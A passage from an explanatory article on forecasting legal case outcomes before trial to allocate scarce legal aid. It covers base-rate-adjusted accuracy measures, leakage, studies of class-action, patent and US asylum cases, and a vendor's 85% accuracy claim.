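# Predicting Case Outcomes Before Trial to Allocate Legal Resources: Methods, Accuracy and Fairness

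## What early outcome prediction is and how its accuracy is measured

Early outcome prediction uses a statistical or language model to estimate how a pending legal case will end, sometimes on the day it opens. The model uses the information in the case file at that point, such as the type of claim, the court, the parties and the first documents. It produces a label ("the tenant loses") or a probability. Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* compares such tools to the work of actuaries, who compute an insurer's future losses from past claims. Much of the interest in these tools comes from a shortage of lawyers.

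A hypothetical legal clinic handles evictions and benefit appeals. Each month 100 people apply, and its lawyers can represent 20. Someone has to decide whether to take each case on the day the file opens, using an intake form, a letter from the landlord and perhaps a short interview. Such shortages are common. Alexander cites a 2017 survey by the largest US funder of civil legal aid, in which 71% of low-income households had had a civil legal need in the past year, and 86% of those problems got inadequate help or none. Five or six rural counties in Georgia have no resident lawyer. A forecast might let the clinic pass over hopeless cases. It might also steer lawyers towards people who would have won without them, because it estimates a client's chance of winning, not how much a lawyer would improve that chance.

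### What a lawyer knows, and when

An early forecast uses only information available when a case opens or soon after. A later-stage model also uses information that emerges as the case proceeds, including motions, rulings, hearings and the court's account of the facts. The boundary between the two depends on the kind of case. The examples below follow US procedure.

When a civil suit is filed, a lawyer can read the plaintiff's allegations and legal claims and learn who the parties are and, in many courts, who the judge is, but the defendant's version is not yet available. A clinic or firm decides at this stage whether to take the client. Some weeks later the defendant answers or asks the court to dismiss the suit, and the ruling on that request gives the first sign of how the judge sees the case. Then comes discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses under oath.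 Discovery can take more lawyer time than any earlier stage, so the choice between settling and continuing matters most just before it starts. By the time a judge considers summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), both sides' evidence is on the record and the lawyers have done most of their work.

In a prosecution, the defence lawyer starts with the charging document, the client's criminal record and usually a police account. The prosecution's evidence and rulings on what a jury may hear arrive over the following weeks or months. A plea offer can come at any point, and the lawyer may have to advise on it before the evidence has been tested in court. Defendants who face jail and cannot afford a lawyer have a right to an appointed one, so a public defender's office has much less freedom than a clinic to turn people away. Instead, it decides which cases get an investigator, an expert or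 a week of a senior lawyer's time.

When an asylum claim opens in immigration court, little may be known beyond the person's nationality, the court, whether the person is in detention, and often the judge. The detailed account of persecution comes with the written application and its supporting statements. Testimony comes only at the final hearing, where the judge weighs its credibility. The government does not pay for a lawyer in these cases, so a legal aid group must decide early whether to represent the person, and later whether to pay for a medical examination or an expert on the home country.

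Even within the first days of a case, the accuracy of a prediction depends on exactly when it is made. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*, describe an experiment by Branting and colleagues that predicted whether a US bar association would investigate or close complaints about lawyers' misconduct. The best of six systems reached an F-score of 0.52 (1 is perfect) using only the text of the complaint. Adding details such as the lawyer's history raised the score only to 0.55, but including the allegation codes that intake staff assign raised it to 0.70. A modest amount of human reading therefore improved the score more than all the other added data, although the codes may already reflect the reader's opinion of whether the complaint had merit.

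Developers also need to decide in advance which outcome a model will predict. Alexander distinguishes the outcome of an event, such as a judge's ruling on one motion, from the outcome of a claim or a whole case. Even an accurate model of motion rulings is of little use to a legal clinic that wants to know whether a tenant will keep her home.

### Forecasting a decision and classifying a decided case

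Medvedeva and colleagues propose that a model forecasts an outcome only if it relies on a description of the case written before the decision. A model that relies on a later description is classifying outcomes, and many works with "prediction" in their titles fail this test. The later description is usually the judgment itself, with the verdict removed. A judge who knows the result may leave out facts that turned out not to matter and dwell on those that did. This is a form of leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs include information that nobody would have had at the time of the supposed forecast. A count of all the filings in a case, taken after it closed, is also leakage because it indicates how long the dispute lasted.

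Researchers disagree about whether to call this task "prediction." *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a collection of UK Employment Tribunal decisions, keeps the term because its creators removed explicit information about outcomes and left only facts and claims. This prevents the model from reading the verdict, but the problem of hindsight remains because the facts still come from decided cases. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing studies mostly start from facts that a judge has already settled on the evidence, which are hard to obtain early in a case. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), also about the Employment Tribunal, warns that models trained on texts from decided cases may only appear to predict.

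Classification can help identify which factors influence a court, among other uses. But the clinic cannot use it on the day a case opens, and its accuracy scores tend to be higher than those of real forecasts. Bail tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, not how a court will rule. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) discusses them separately for that reason.

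### From tax disputes to the Supreme Court

Researchers have tried to forecast court decisions by calculation since the 1950s. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) describes Kort's 1957 study of the US Supreme Court and a 1963 article in which Nagel compared three quantitative methods. Machine-learning work began in 1974, when Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard forecast the outcomes of Canadian real estate tax disputes with the nearest-neighbour method. This method describes each case by a list of features, finds the few past cases most similar to the new one, and predicts the result that most of them had. *A Brief History of the Changing Roles of Case Prediction* (Ashley, 2019) traces a later move towards predicting directly from the text of cases. Researchers also built decision trees for the Supreme Court's 2002–2003 term that matched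 or beat a number of legal experts, but the trees worked only for one fixed set of nine justices. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) removed that restriction with a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. In the version published in a journal in 2017, the model correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes across two centuries of the Court's cases.

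That is a forecast by Medvedeva and colleagues' test, since the inputs exist before the decision, but it is not an early one. The inputs include what the lower court did, the month of oral argument and the time since then, and a new file at a clinic has no equivalent for any of these.

### When 80% is good and when it is worthless

Is 70.2% a good result? The answer depends on how well one could do with no model at all. The base rate is the share of cases with the most common outcome, which is also the accuracy of somebody who guesses that outcome every time. A fairer score than raw accuracy is the gain over the base rate:

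gain = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

The gain is the share of the naive guesser's errors that the model removes. A gain of 100% means the model makes no errors, and a gain of zero means it is right no more often than the naive guesser.

Each row of the table applies this to 100 invented cases. Clients win 50 cases in the first row and 20 in each of the other two. Accuracy is 80% in every row.

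| Forecaster and cases | Winners it labels "win" | Losers it labels "lose" | Accuracy | Base rate | Gain | Macro F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model; 50 win, 50 lose | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0.80 |
| Model; 20 win, 80 lose | 12 of 20 | 68 of 80 | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0.71 |
| "Everybody loses"; 20 win, 80 lose | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0.44 |

The model in the first row avoids 30 of the 50 errors that guessing would make, which is a strong result. The rule in the bottom row needs no computer and gives the clinic no information about any applicant. If 90 of the 100 clients lost, a model with 80% accuracy would make 20 errors and the rule would make 10.

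The model in the middle row has a gain of zero, but the clinic could still use it. Of the 24 files it labels "win", 12 do win, compared with 20 in 100 for applicants generally. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every error equally.

The macro F-score captures part of the difference. It is based on precision and recall, which are calculated for each outcome. For wins, precision is the share of cases labelled "win" that were won, and recall is the share of won cases that the model labelled "win". The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. For wins in the middle row, precision is 12/24 and recall is 12/20, so the F-score is about 0.55. For losses it is 0.87. The macro F-score averages these two scores with equal weight, so poor performance on the rare outcome lowers it even if the model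 does well on the common one. Some papers instead weight each outcome by its number of cases, as in the bar-complaint scores above, which gives the common outcome more influence on the result.

The Supreme Court model's measured gain depends heavily on what it is compared with. The Court affirmed in 16,718 of the 28,009 cases that Katz and colleagues counted, so always guessing "affirm" is right 59.7% of the time, and the model removes about 26% of that rule's errors. But although the Court mainly affirmed for most of its history, it reversed in 63% of cases over the 35 terms before the study. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, the 2017 journal version, reports that guessing the more common outcome of the previous ten terms is right 67.5% of the time. The model removes only about 8% of that rule's errors. This comparison is harsh on the model because the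 researchers chose the ten-term window with hindsight, which favors the rule. The model correctly predicted only half of the reversals, and the researchers report that it lost ground against the simple rules in the years under Chief Justice Roberts.

Alexander cites a 2021 model by McConnell and colleagues that predicted rulings on motions in civil litigation with 64.4% accuracy, against a naive baseline of 50.1%. That is a relative gain of about 29%, larger than the Supreme Court model's on either comparison. The two tasks differ too much to say which model is better, but ranking the models by accuracy alone would reverse their order of improvement over guessing.

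### Ranking, probabilities and time

A clinic with twenty places mostly needs a model that ranks its applicants correctly. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the middle row of the table there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one winner and one loser. The model ranks the winner higher in 816 pairs, ties the two in 688 because it gives both the same label, and ranks the loser higher in 96. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 1,160/1,600, or 0.725. A model that predicts everybody loses ties every pair and scores 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the base rate in the way accuracy does, which makes it useful for comparing courts.

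The AUC does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. If a model's probabilities were all halved, the ranking and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but an applicant with a real 60% chance would appear to have 30%. A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that among cases given a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out that way. A clinic needs calibrated probabilities if it sets a cut-off, such as taking no case below 20%, or weighs the chance of winning against what the client stands to lose. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that gave all 100 applicants in the lower rows a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the clinic choose among them.

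All these scores depend on which cases the researcher holds back for testing. Medvedeva and colleagues point out that most studies test on a random subset, so the model trains on cases from the same years as the ones it must predict. A clinic, however, has to predict future cases. A chronological split imitates this by testing only on cases later than those used for training. Katz and colleagues did this term by term, so their model forecast a January decision without learning from any ruling since the term began in October.

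The drift in the Supreme Court's reversal rate shows why this matters, since a guesser who relied on the Court's whole history would still predict "affirm" today. Statutes also change, and more abruptly. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test covering 31 types of statutory revision because researchers had neither designed nor evaluated the leading models for them. A chronological split does not prevent leakage, however. A model trained on old judgments and tested only on new ones can still be reading facts that a judge wrote down after deciding, so a reader has to check the dates of the input documents as well as those of the test cases.

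## Forecasting from the first documents in a case

To build an early forecast, a developer chooses a cut-off date, such as the day the plaintiff files suit. The developer then collects past cases, finds out how each one ended, and reconstructs what a lawyer could have known about it on its cut-off date. The developer trains a model on the older cases to predict the outcome from that early information, and tests it on the newer ones.

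Reconstructing what was known at the cut-off date is easy to get wrong because researchers usually download a case's record after the case has closed. US courts keep a docket for each case, a dated list of filings, hearings and orders with a short description of each. Removing entries dated after the cut-off is simple, but the names of the judge and lawyers at the top of the docket may also have changed since the case opened. The defendant's lawyers often appear only weeks after filing, so a model that uses their names relies on information that wasn't available on the first day. A lawyer's past win rate should count only cases that ended before the cut-off date, because a rate computed over the whole dataset includes the result of the case being predicted.

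Alexander's list of possible inputs covers the facts, claims and arguments, the people involved, the court, and features a developer can calculate, such as the judge's caseload or how often the lawyers have appeared before that judge. Much of this is missing on the first day of a federal suit. The available inputs are the complaint (in which the plaintiff sets out the facts and legal claims), the court, the names of the parties, the plaintiff's lawyer, usually the judge, and the type of claim, which the plaintiff picks from a standard list.

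Testing on later cases is complicated because some lawsuits take years to end. A developer who trains a model in January 2020 can use only cases that have ended by then, and among suits filed in 2019 those are the quick ones, such as early dismissals. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) started from 550,439 civil cases filed in federal courts in 2016 and 2017, and about 7% were still open when the project downloaded the dockets at least four years after filing. A developer therefore has to choose between recent cases, which over-represent quick endings, and older cases, which may reflect outdated law. Some researchers avoid the issue by splitting their cases at random, but *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), which covers 102,721 US civil cases, tests on later ones.

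### Working out how a case ended

Federal courts record an official outcome for each case, but Vacek, Teo and colleagues (2019) found in *Litigation Analytics* that these records are often wrong, apparently because clerks in different courts interpret the categories differently. The researchers, most of whom worked at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, trained a system to identify outcomes from the docket instead.

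Working out from a docket how a case ended takes more than a keyword search, since a docket may contain an entry such as "Settlement conference held. Case not settled." In one example, the last entries show only that the court closed the case and disposed of the pending motions, which looks like a dismissal. But an earlier entry shows that the case had settled, because one side had accepted an offer of judgment, a formal offer to end the case on stated terms.

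The system scores docket entries with three models. One scores each entry on its own, using the words in it. The other two read the entries in sequence, because a later entry can change what an earlier one means. For example, a judge may dismiss a complaint over a correctable defect, and the plaintiff may file a corrected version soon afterwards. A fourth model combines the three sets of scores, hand-written rules help to separate settlements from other dismissals, and human reviewers check doubtful cases. Annotators labelled 10,602 dockets by hand to train and test the system. On the dockets held back for testing, its average F-score was 0.92. It scored 0.93 for settlements but only 0.76 for verdicts, which are rare. About 22% of the cases it labelled as verdicts had ended in some other way.

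A large language model can do the same job with less engineering, though not necessarily more accurately. Stoškus (2026), in *Predicting Patent Litigation Outcomes Using Large Language Model-Based Data Extraction*, used one to label 29,084 patent suits. Its labels matched hand coding in 81.1% of a sample of 300, so nearly one in five of the outcomes on which the forecasts are based may be wrong.

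The effect on a model's score depends on the kind of error. Suppose there are two possible outcomes and a share e of the labels is wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is a will then appear to have this accuracy:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term covers cases where the prediction and the label are both wrong, which are scored as correct. With 10% of labels wrong, a model that is truly right 70% of the time scores 66%, and a perfect model scores 90%. Random errors therefore make a good forecast look worse than it is. Systematic errors can make a forecast look better than it is. If the clerks in one court record most settlements as dismissals, a model that has the court as an input will learn to predict "dismissed" there, and those predictions will be scored as correct even when the case settled.

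Even a careful reader of dockets has to decide what counts as a settlement. A plaintiff who drops a case may have given up or may have been paid, and some courts require parties who have settled to file a voluntary dismissal. Alexander and colleagues examined 346,916 closed federal cases and found an agreement between the parties in 57% of them when they counted every voluntary dismissal as one, but in only 30% when they left out dismissals with no sign of agreement on the docket. They also found almost 40,000 such resolutions that were missing from the main official database, which allows only one outcome per case even if one defendant settles and another goes to trial. Settlement terms are usually confidential, so the label "settled" does not show whether the client received $500 or $50,000.

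Paying for data does not remove these problems. Alexander cites a comparison of commercial research products in which their counts of one Texas judge's summary judgment opinions in patent cases ranged from nine to 32.

### Forecasting from the complaint alone

Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, used the complaint alone to try to predict the outcomes of US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. They collected about 10,800 complaints from 2012 to 2022. They kept the plaintiff's account of the facts and the allegations, but removed the introduction, which contains details about the judge, and background about the parties, so that a model had to rely on the particulars of the case. By their definition of a loss, plaintiffs lost 50.8% of the cases, which is the base rate.

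Models given the start of the combined text, up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments, about 1,500 words in all), were right about 63% of the time, making roughly a quarter fewer errors than the naive guesser. Models given only the allegations reached 65% to 66%, although this test left out about 2,000 complaints in which the researchers' software had found no allegations. The best score, 66.8%, came from treating each allegation as a separate example. I would put less weight on this score because allegations from the same complaint share an outcome and often much of their wording. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can match them to each other. The researchers do not report keeping all of a complaint's allegations in the same set.

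The definition of a win matters more than any of these differences. Semo and colleagues counted every settlement as a win for the plaintiff (48.6% of cases) and every uncontested dismissal as a loss (42.2%). About 91% of the labels therefore depend on telling a settlement from an uncontested dismissal, a distinction that dockets record inconsistently. Judges dismissed only 7% of the cases at the defendant's request. The model therefore mostly predicts whether a company will pay to end a suit, which is useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, rather than whether the claim is legally sound.

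Some of the model's success may also come from recognising the type of claim. The researchers found that the word with the most influence on one model's prediction for an overtime complaint was "flsa", the abbreviation of the Fair Labor Standards Act. Outcomes differ greatly between types of claim. Among federal cases with a single recorded outcome, Alexander and colleagues found that 75% to 80% of suits under that act ended in a settlement or voluntary dismissal, compared with about 15% or less of suits over prison conditions. Guessing the most common outcome for each type of claim would give a tougher baseline than 50.8%, and a clinic could do it from a printed table.

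Semo and colleagues also split their cases at random. Several firms often sue over the same product or data breach, so near-copies of a complaint can end up in both the training and test sets. Accuracy on future class actions could well be lower than 63%.

The 2021 model by McConnell and colleagues produced a similar result in a different setting. It predicted rulings on motions in injury and vehicle cases in state trial courts, with a gain of about 29% over the base rate. Its best version used AdaBoost, a method that builds a series of small decision trees, each giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

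*Using Text Analytics to Predict Litigation Outcomes*, by Alexander, al Jadda and colleagues, describes a project on employment suits that began in spring 2018 at the request of an Atlanta law firm representing workers. Such firms often earn a fee only if the client wins, so they have a direct interest in a forecast at intake. The chapter offers preliminary results and advice for researchers who want to predict trial court outcomes in one area of law.

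### Why a lawyer's name can predict success

In Stoškus's patent study, the characteristics of the lawyers and the court were the strongest predictors of whether a suit would survive early dismissal. The best model had an AUC of 0.771 on that task, and adding the text of the patent did not help. The result does not show that hiring an experienced lawyer saves a weak case.

Alexander's explanation is that lawyers choose their cases, so a model that uses a lawyer's name may be benefiting from the lawyer's own judgement about which claims are strong. For example, suppose that two lawyers are equally skilled, and that strong claims win 70% of the time and weak ones 30%, whoever handles them. The first lawyer takes 90 strong claims and 10 weak ones and wins 66. The second takes 30 strong claims and 70 weak ones and wins 42. A model given only names and results will predict a much higher chance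 of winning for the first lawyer's clients. That forecast is good as long as both lawyers keep choosing cases as before. But if a clinic sends the first lawyer a weak claim because of that record, the client's chance of winning is still 30%.

Applicants to a legal clinic usually have no lawyer at intake. If a model is trained on represented clients, its data include only cases that a lawyer thought worth taking, so its forecasts may be too optimistic for people whom every lawyer turned away.

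Measuring the lawyer's work instead of the lawyer's name does not fully solve this. *Does Lawyering Matter?* predicts summary judgment rulings in 444 federal employment cases from features of both sides' briefs, such as sentence length, the number of citations and words like "obviously". Those briefs arrive far too late for an early forecast. A strong case may also be easier to write about, so good writing could predict success without causing it.

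Judges are easier to study because federal courts generally assign cases to them at random within a district, so the mix of cases is unlikely to explain why one judge dismisses far more suits than another in the same district. Judge identity also matters in asylum cases. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) compared models each trained on a single French judge's child custody rulings with a general model trained on many judges' rulings. The best single-judge model reached an F-score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model. But the top scores come from the most predictable judges. Across all the rulings, 67% placed the child with the mother, and a judge who nearly always does so is easy to predict.

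### Testing the 85% claim

Pre/Dicta, a US company, sells predictions of how federal judges will rule on motions to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the court to throw out a suit early. According to Dewey B Strategic, a legal technology blog, the company has profiled 750 federal judges and trained its algorithm on more than 50,000 motions, and its predictions are right 85% of the time. The user enters only a docket number, and the software does not read the complaint or consider the law. LexBlog gives the same accuracy figure in a report on the company's expansion to other types of motion, and says the company's data cover more than 3.5 million cases. Neither report gives a base rate or describes a test of the predictions.

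The docket number is less mysterious than it sounds. It identifies the case, and the software can then look up the judge, the parties, the lawyers and the type of claim. All of these could plausibly help to predict a ruling. Whether 85% is impressive depends on how often judges make the more common ruling:

| Share of motions with the more common ruling | Accuracy of always guessing it | Gain over the base rate at 85% accuracy |
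|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 85% | 85% | 0% |

Pre/Dicta would far outperform McConnell and colleagues' model if rulings split evenly, but its gain would be about the same as the class-action model's if judges rule the same way on 80% of the motions in the test. The company would also need to explain how it counts motions granted in part, since counting them as full grants could change both the accuracy and the base rate.

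Each judge's own record is an even more useful baseline. Other products already show how often a judge grants a given type of motion, so a buyer needs to know how much Pre/Dicta's profiles of judges, parties and lawyers add to that record. A convincing test would use only motions decided after the training data ended, with all the lawyers' and judges' statistics calculated only from data available by then. It would include every motion for which a customer could have asked for a prediction. Many motions never get a ruling because the plaintiff amends the complaint or the parties settle, and the company should report how many of these it left out. It should also report whether the software gives no prediction in hard cases.

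Outsiders could run such a test without seeing the algorithm, by recording predictions for pending motions and waiting for the judges to rule. With 400 rulings, an observed accuracy of 85% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Alexander found the performance of commercial tools in general difficult to assess, because access is expensive or unavailable and vendors do not always make their inputs clear.

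### Language models that may already know the result

Large language models make complaints easier to use, but they also introduce leakage through their training data, which may include news reports, court opinions and law firms' announcements about the test cases. Given a 2019 complaint against a well-known company, a model may predict a settlement because its training data included a report of one. A check of the input documents will miss this leakage because the complaint contains nothing written after the cut-off date.

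Earlier, much smaller language models showed hints of this problem. Semo and colleagues compared CaseLawBERT, a model trained on US court decisions, with the general-purpose model BERT. Other researchers had found that CaseLawBERT led by 7.6 points of macro F-score on a Supreme Court task drawn from the same body of decisions. On the class-action complaints, which neither model had been trained on, its lead in accuracy was less than two points. Semo and colleagues suspect that the difference in the data explains the smaller lead.

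Testing on cases decided after the model's training data ends ensures that the data doesn't include the verdicts. The data may still include reports of an early ruling or settlement talks in cases that were pending at that point, so cases filed after the data ends are a safer test of forecasts made on the day of filing. The developer must also use the same version of the model throughout and turn off web search. Removing the parties' names is a weaker safeguard, because unusual facts may still identify the case.

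If a model's training data ended a year ago, a test on cases that have opened and closed since then includes only cases that lasted less than a year. The model's accuracy on them may not hold for a dispute that lasts three years. The best solution, though slow, is to record a forecast for every new case on the day it opens and then wait until nearly all of them have ended.

Some recent projects use a language model to prepare data and leave the prediction to a simpler model. Stoškus's model extracts outcomes from dockets, and conventional methods such as decision trees then forecast the result from information about the patent, the court and the lawyers. Zambrano uses a language model to turn custody rulings into a table of features, from which conventional models predict where the child will live. This is outcome classification, because the features come from rulings judges had already written.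 The same approach could work for an early forecast if the language model read only complaints or intake notes. A lawyer could then check each extracted fact against the document. The danger of remembered results would remain, however, if the language model also had to judge something vague, such as the strength of the evidence.

Forecasts also get worse over time for reasons unrelated to memory. When Stoškus split the patent cases at 2016, the model predicted settlements less well in the later cases. Stoškus attributes this decline to changes in patent litigation over the period.

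### How well lawyers forecast

A clinic that rejects a model will still rely on a forecast, usually an experienced lawyer's. Semo and colleagues compared human predictions with their model's on 200 of their class-action complaints. Legal experts from their company and final-year law students read the same parts of each complaint that the model could use, without looking anything up, and predicted whether the plaintiff would win. They were right in 53.5% of cases, and the model in 63%. Plaintiffs won 108 of the 200 cases by the study's definition, so always predicting a win would have been right 54% of the time, slightly more often than the people were.

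The comparison favored the model. It had learned from thousands of examples that a settlement counts as a win and an uncontested dismissal as a loss, whereas a lawyer asked who will "win" may think first of what a judge would decide. The human readers also could not question a client or look up the defendant, as they would in practice. They did better on the 45 cases in which they felt confident, getting 60% right. The model got 67% of these right, a difference of only about three cases.

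The model's advantage in calibration was larger. Semo and colleagues grouped predictions by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 17.5 percentage points for the human readers and 5.1 for the model. Temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's scores by a single number, reduced the model's gap to 2.3. The human figure is rougher because the readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 instead of giving probabilities.

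Studies of practising lawyers also find overconfidence. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) asked 481 US lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the minimum result they hoped to achieve and their chance of achieving it. When the cases ended, 44% had fallen short of that minimum. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons they might fail did not improve their calibration. These lawyers knew their cases well and were forecasting at a late stage, so there is little reason to expect forecasts based on a short intake interview to be better calibrated.

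Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, studied decisions instead of stated probabilities, using 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. They counted an error whenever a side had rejected an offer at least as good as the result it got. Plaintiffs made this error in 61% of cases, at an average cost of about $43,000. Defendants made it in only 24%, but their errors cost about $1.1 million on average. A high error rate does not prove that the forecasts were bad, because rejecting a small, certain offer can be a reasonable gamble even if it usually fails. The sample also leaves out every case in which the two sides' forecasts were close enough for them to settle.

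A clinic could make a fairer comparison with its own files. Its lawyers would use everything they had learned at the interview to write down each applicant's percentage chance of success before seeing the model's forecast. The clinic could then score both sets of forecasts on the same cases, using the same definition of success. It would also need outcomes for the applicants it turned away, because otherwise it could check only the forecasts that had led it to take a case.

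## Asylum cases predicted at opening and at decision

A 2017 conference on artificial intelligence and law in London included two studies of US immigration courts. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) tried to forecast whether a judge would grant asylum from the information available when the case opened. In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, Chen and Eagel (2017) used information up to the day of the decision. Daniel Chen of the Toulouse School of Economics worked on both. The reported accuracy was about 80% for the early model and 82% for the later one, but this small difference is not enough to conclude that waiting for the hearing adds almost nothing to a forecast.

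Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) repeated the comparison in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*. They reported accuracy of 71% to 81% for early predictions and 80% to 87% for later ones, and described the early models as only slightly less accurate. But the two studies differed in their records, tests and base rates, and the early model may have included information from later in the case.

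### What the judge and the applicant's nationality predict

An immigration court case begins with a notice to appear, and the applicant then learns the time and place of the first hearing and the judge's name. Dunn and colleagues used data from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the Justice Department agency that runs these courts. To avoid leakage, they talked to immigration lawyers and then marked whether each item in the data would be available at that first notice. They kept the applicant's nationality and language, the court and hearing location, the date of the notice, the type of application, whether the applicant had a lawyer, and the judge's identity and biography.

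Judges granted asylum in 35% of the 602,500 records, so the base rate, meaning the accuracy of always predicting denial, is about 65%. The researchers trained random forests on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest, adding inputs in steps.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Gain over the base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 71.5% | 18% | 0.74 |
| Judge, date of notice | 73.2% | 23% | 0.77 |
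| Judge, nationality | 76.4% | 33% | 0.82 |
| Judge, nationality, date of notice | 77.8% | 37% | 0.84 |
| Full model | 81.6% | 47% | 0.88 |

Dunn and colleagues report 76% accuracy using only the judge and nationality, and only their full model exceeds 80%. In their abstract, however, they attribute the 80% accuracy to those two inputs alone. Chen, Dunn and colleagues (2018) keep the 80% figure in the abstract of a later version but no longer attribute it to the judge and nationality alone.

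The judge's name helps predict the outcome because judges in the same court differ widely. TRAC, a nonprofit that obtains immigration court records under the Freedom of Information Act, publishes each judge's denial rate. Its *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) reports that rates in San Francisco ranged from 9.4% to 97.1% over six years. Immigration courts, like federal district courts, generally assign cases at random, so the judges themselves probably account for most of that gap. Nationality is harder to interpret. In Dunn and colleagues' data, 53% of Chinese applicants won asylum, compared with 8.7% of Salvadorans, and some of that difference may reflect conditions in the two countries.

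### Was the full model really early?

The input most likely to have leaked information from after the case opened is whether the applicant had a lawyer. Applicants waited 1,030 days on average for a decision in fiscal year 2019, according to TRAC's *Record Number of Asylum Cases in FY 2019*, so a person with no lawyer at the first notice could have years to find one. Dunn and colleagues mention seeking a lawyer as one of the few ways to improve the odds after the notice arrives. They do not explain how they determined who had a lawyer when it arrived. If the database counted anyone who ever had a lawyer as represented, the model used information about which applicants later persuaded a lawyer to take their case.

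Knowing whether an applicant has a lawyer would help predict the outcome. TRAC found that judges denied 91% of applicants without a lawyer. Raman and colleagues, using a much broader set of proceedings, found that 26.3% of people with lawyers won asylum, compared with 2.7% of those without. The judge and the hearing location can also change after the first notice, though this is a milder problem.

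Chen's later work adds to the doubt. *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) reprints the table of results but labels the last row "Full model at case completion" and gives 78% as the accuracy at opening. A set of slides, *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts* (2018), has the same label and figure. Neither explains why the model that the 2017 study presented as early is now labelled as late. The safer figure for an early forecast is therefore 78%, a gain of 37% over the base rate.

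Repeated records are another possible source of leakage. Dunn and colleagues mention that the raw data contain several records for some cases, but they do not report merging them or keeping each case's records together in either the training or the test set. If they did neither, a model could match a test record to a training record from the same case, as with the allegations in the class-action study. Records of relatives who applied together could cause the same problem.

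The table suggests that repeats contributed little to the 78% accuracy. Judge, nationality and exact date together come close to identifying a single case, so if repeats were common, adding the date to the other two should have raised accuracy noticeably, but it added only 1.4 percentage points. This conclusion is less certain for the full model's extra four points, because its additional inputs would make matching more precise. The researchers also tested the full model on a dataset about 20% smaller, because they lost records when merging in the judges' biographies, but they report that the overall statistics stayed the same.

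### Forecasting one year at a time

Chen and Eagel analyzed 492,903 asylum hearings held before 441 judges from 1981 to 2013. They combined TRAC's data with weather records and news reports to produce 137 features, including the size of the applicant's family, the number of hearings the judge had that day, the temperature, and how often words such as "genocide" appeared in the news. For each year, they trained a random forest on all cases up to the previous 31 December and used it to predict outcomes over the next twelve months. By 2013, its predictions were correct 82% of the time.

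Chen and Eagel identified a leak in this version of the model. One feature, the judge's average grant rate, excluded the current decision but included the judge's future ones. It was among the most heavily used features, with about 18% of the total weight. When the researchers removed all forward-looking features, the model's accuracy averaged 79% over the whole period.

The original model's counts of right and wrong predictions give an accuracy of 78.1% over all the hearings, close to the 79% average after the leak was removed. Removing the leak therefore seems to have had little effect on accuracy. The 82% reported for the original model is not comparable with that average because it covers only the end of the period. Other inputs also indicated how lenient a judge was, and the corrected model gave 9% of its weight to the number of grants among the judge's previous five decisions.

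The evidence missing from the later model matters more than the leak. The model's data include no testimony, no written account of persecution, no medical evidence and no assessment of whether the judge believed the applicant. Compared with the early model's data, they mostly add information about the judge, the court and the day of the hearing. We therefore cannot use the later model's accuracy to estimate how much a forecast would improve once someone had read the evidence.

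Chen and Eagel trace about 40% of the errors to applicants of one nationality at one New York hearing location in the early 2000s. They identify the country as Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and point to the war there from 1998 to 2003. But the model made 108,076 errors, and 40% of those is about 43,000. Even in Dunn and colleagues' larger dataset, the fifth most common nationality, Colombian, has only 27,713 records, and Congolese applicants are not in the top five. Perhaps the 40% refers only to errors from those years, or perhaps the researchers misread the nationality code. They may also have misread another code, because they report that people fighting deportation won asylum more often than those who had applied voluntarily, while Chen, citing the same study in a 2018 article, reports the reverse.

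### Why 80% and 82% are not comparable

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Base rate | Gain over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues: judge, nationality, date | Random split | 77.8% | 65% | 37% |
| Dunn and colleagues: full model | Random split | 81.6% | 65% | 47% |
| Chen and Eagel: original model, all hearings | Year by year | 78.1% | 74.7% | 13% |
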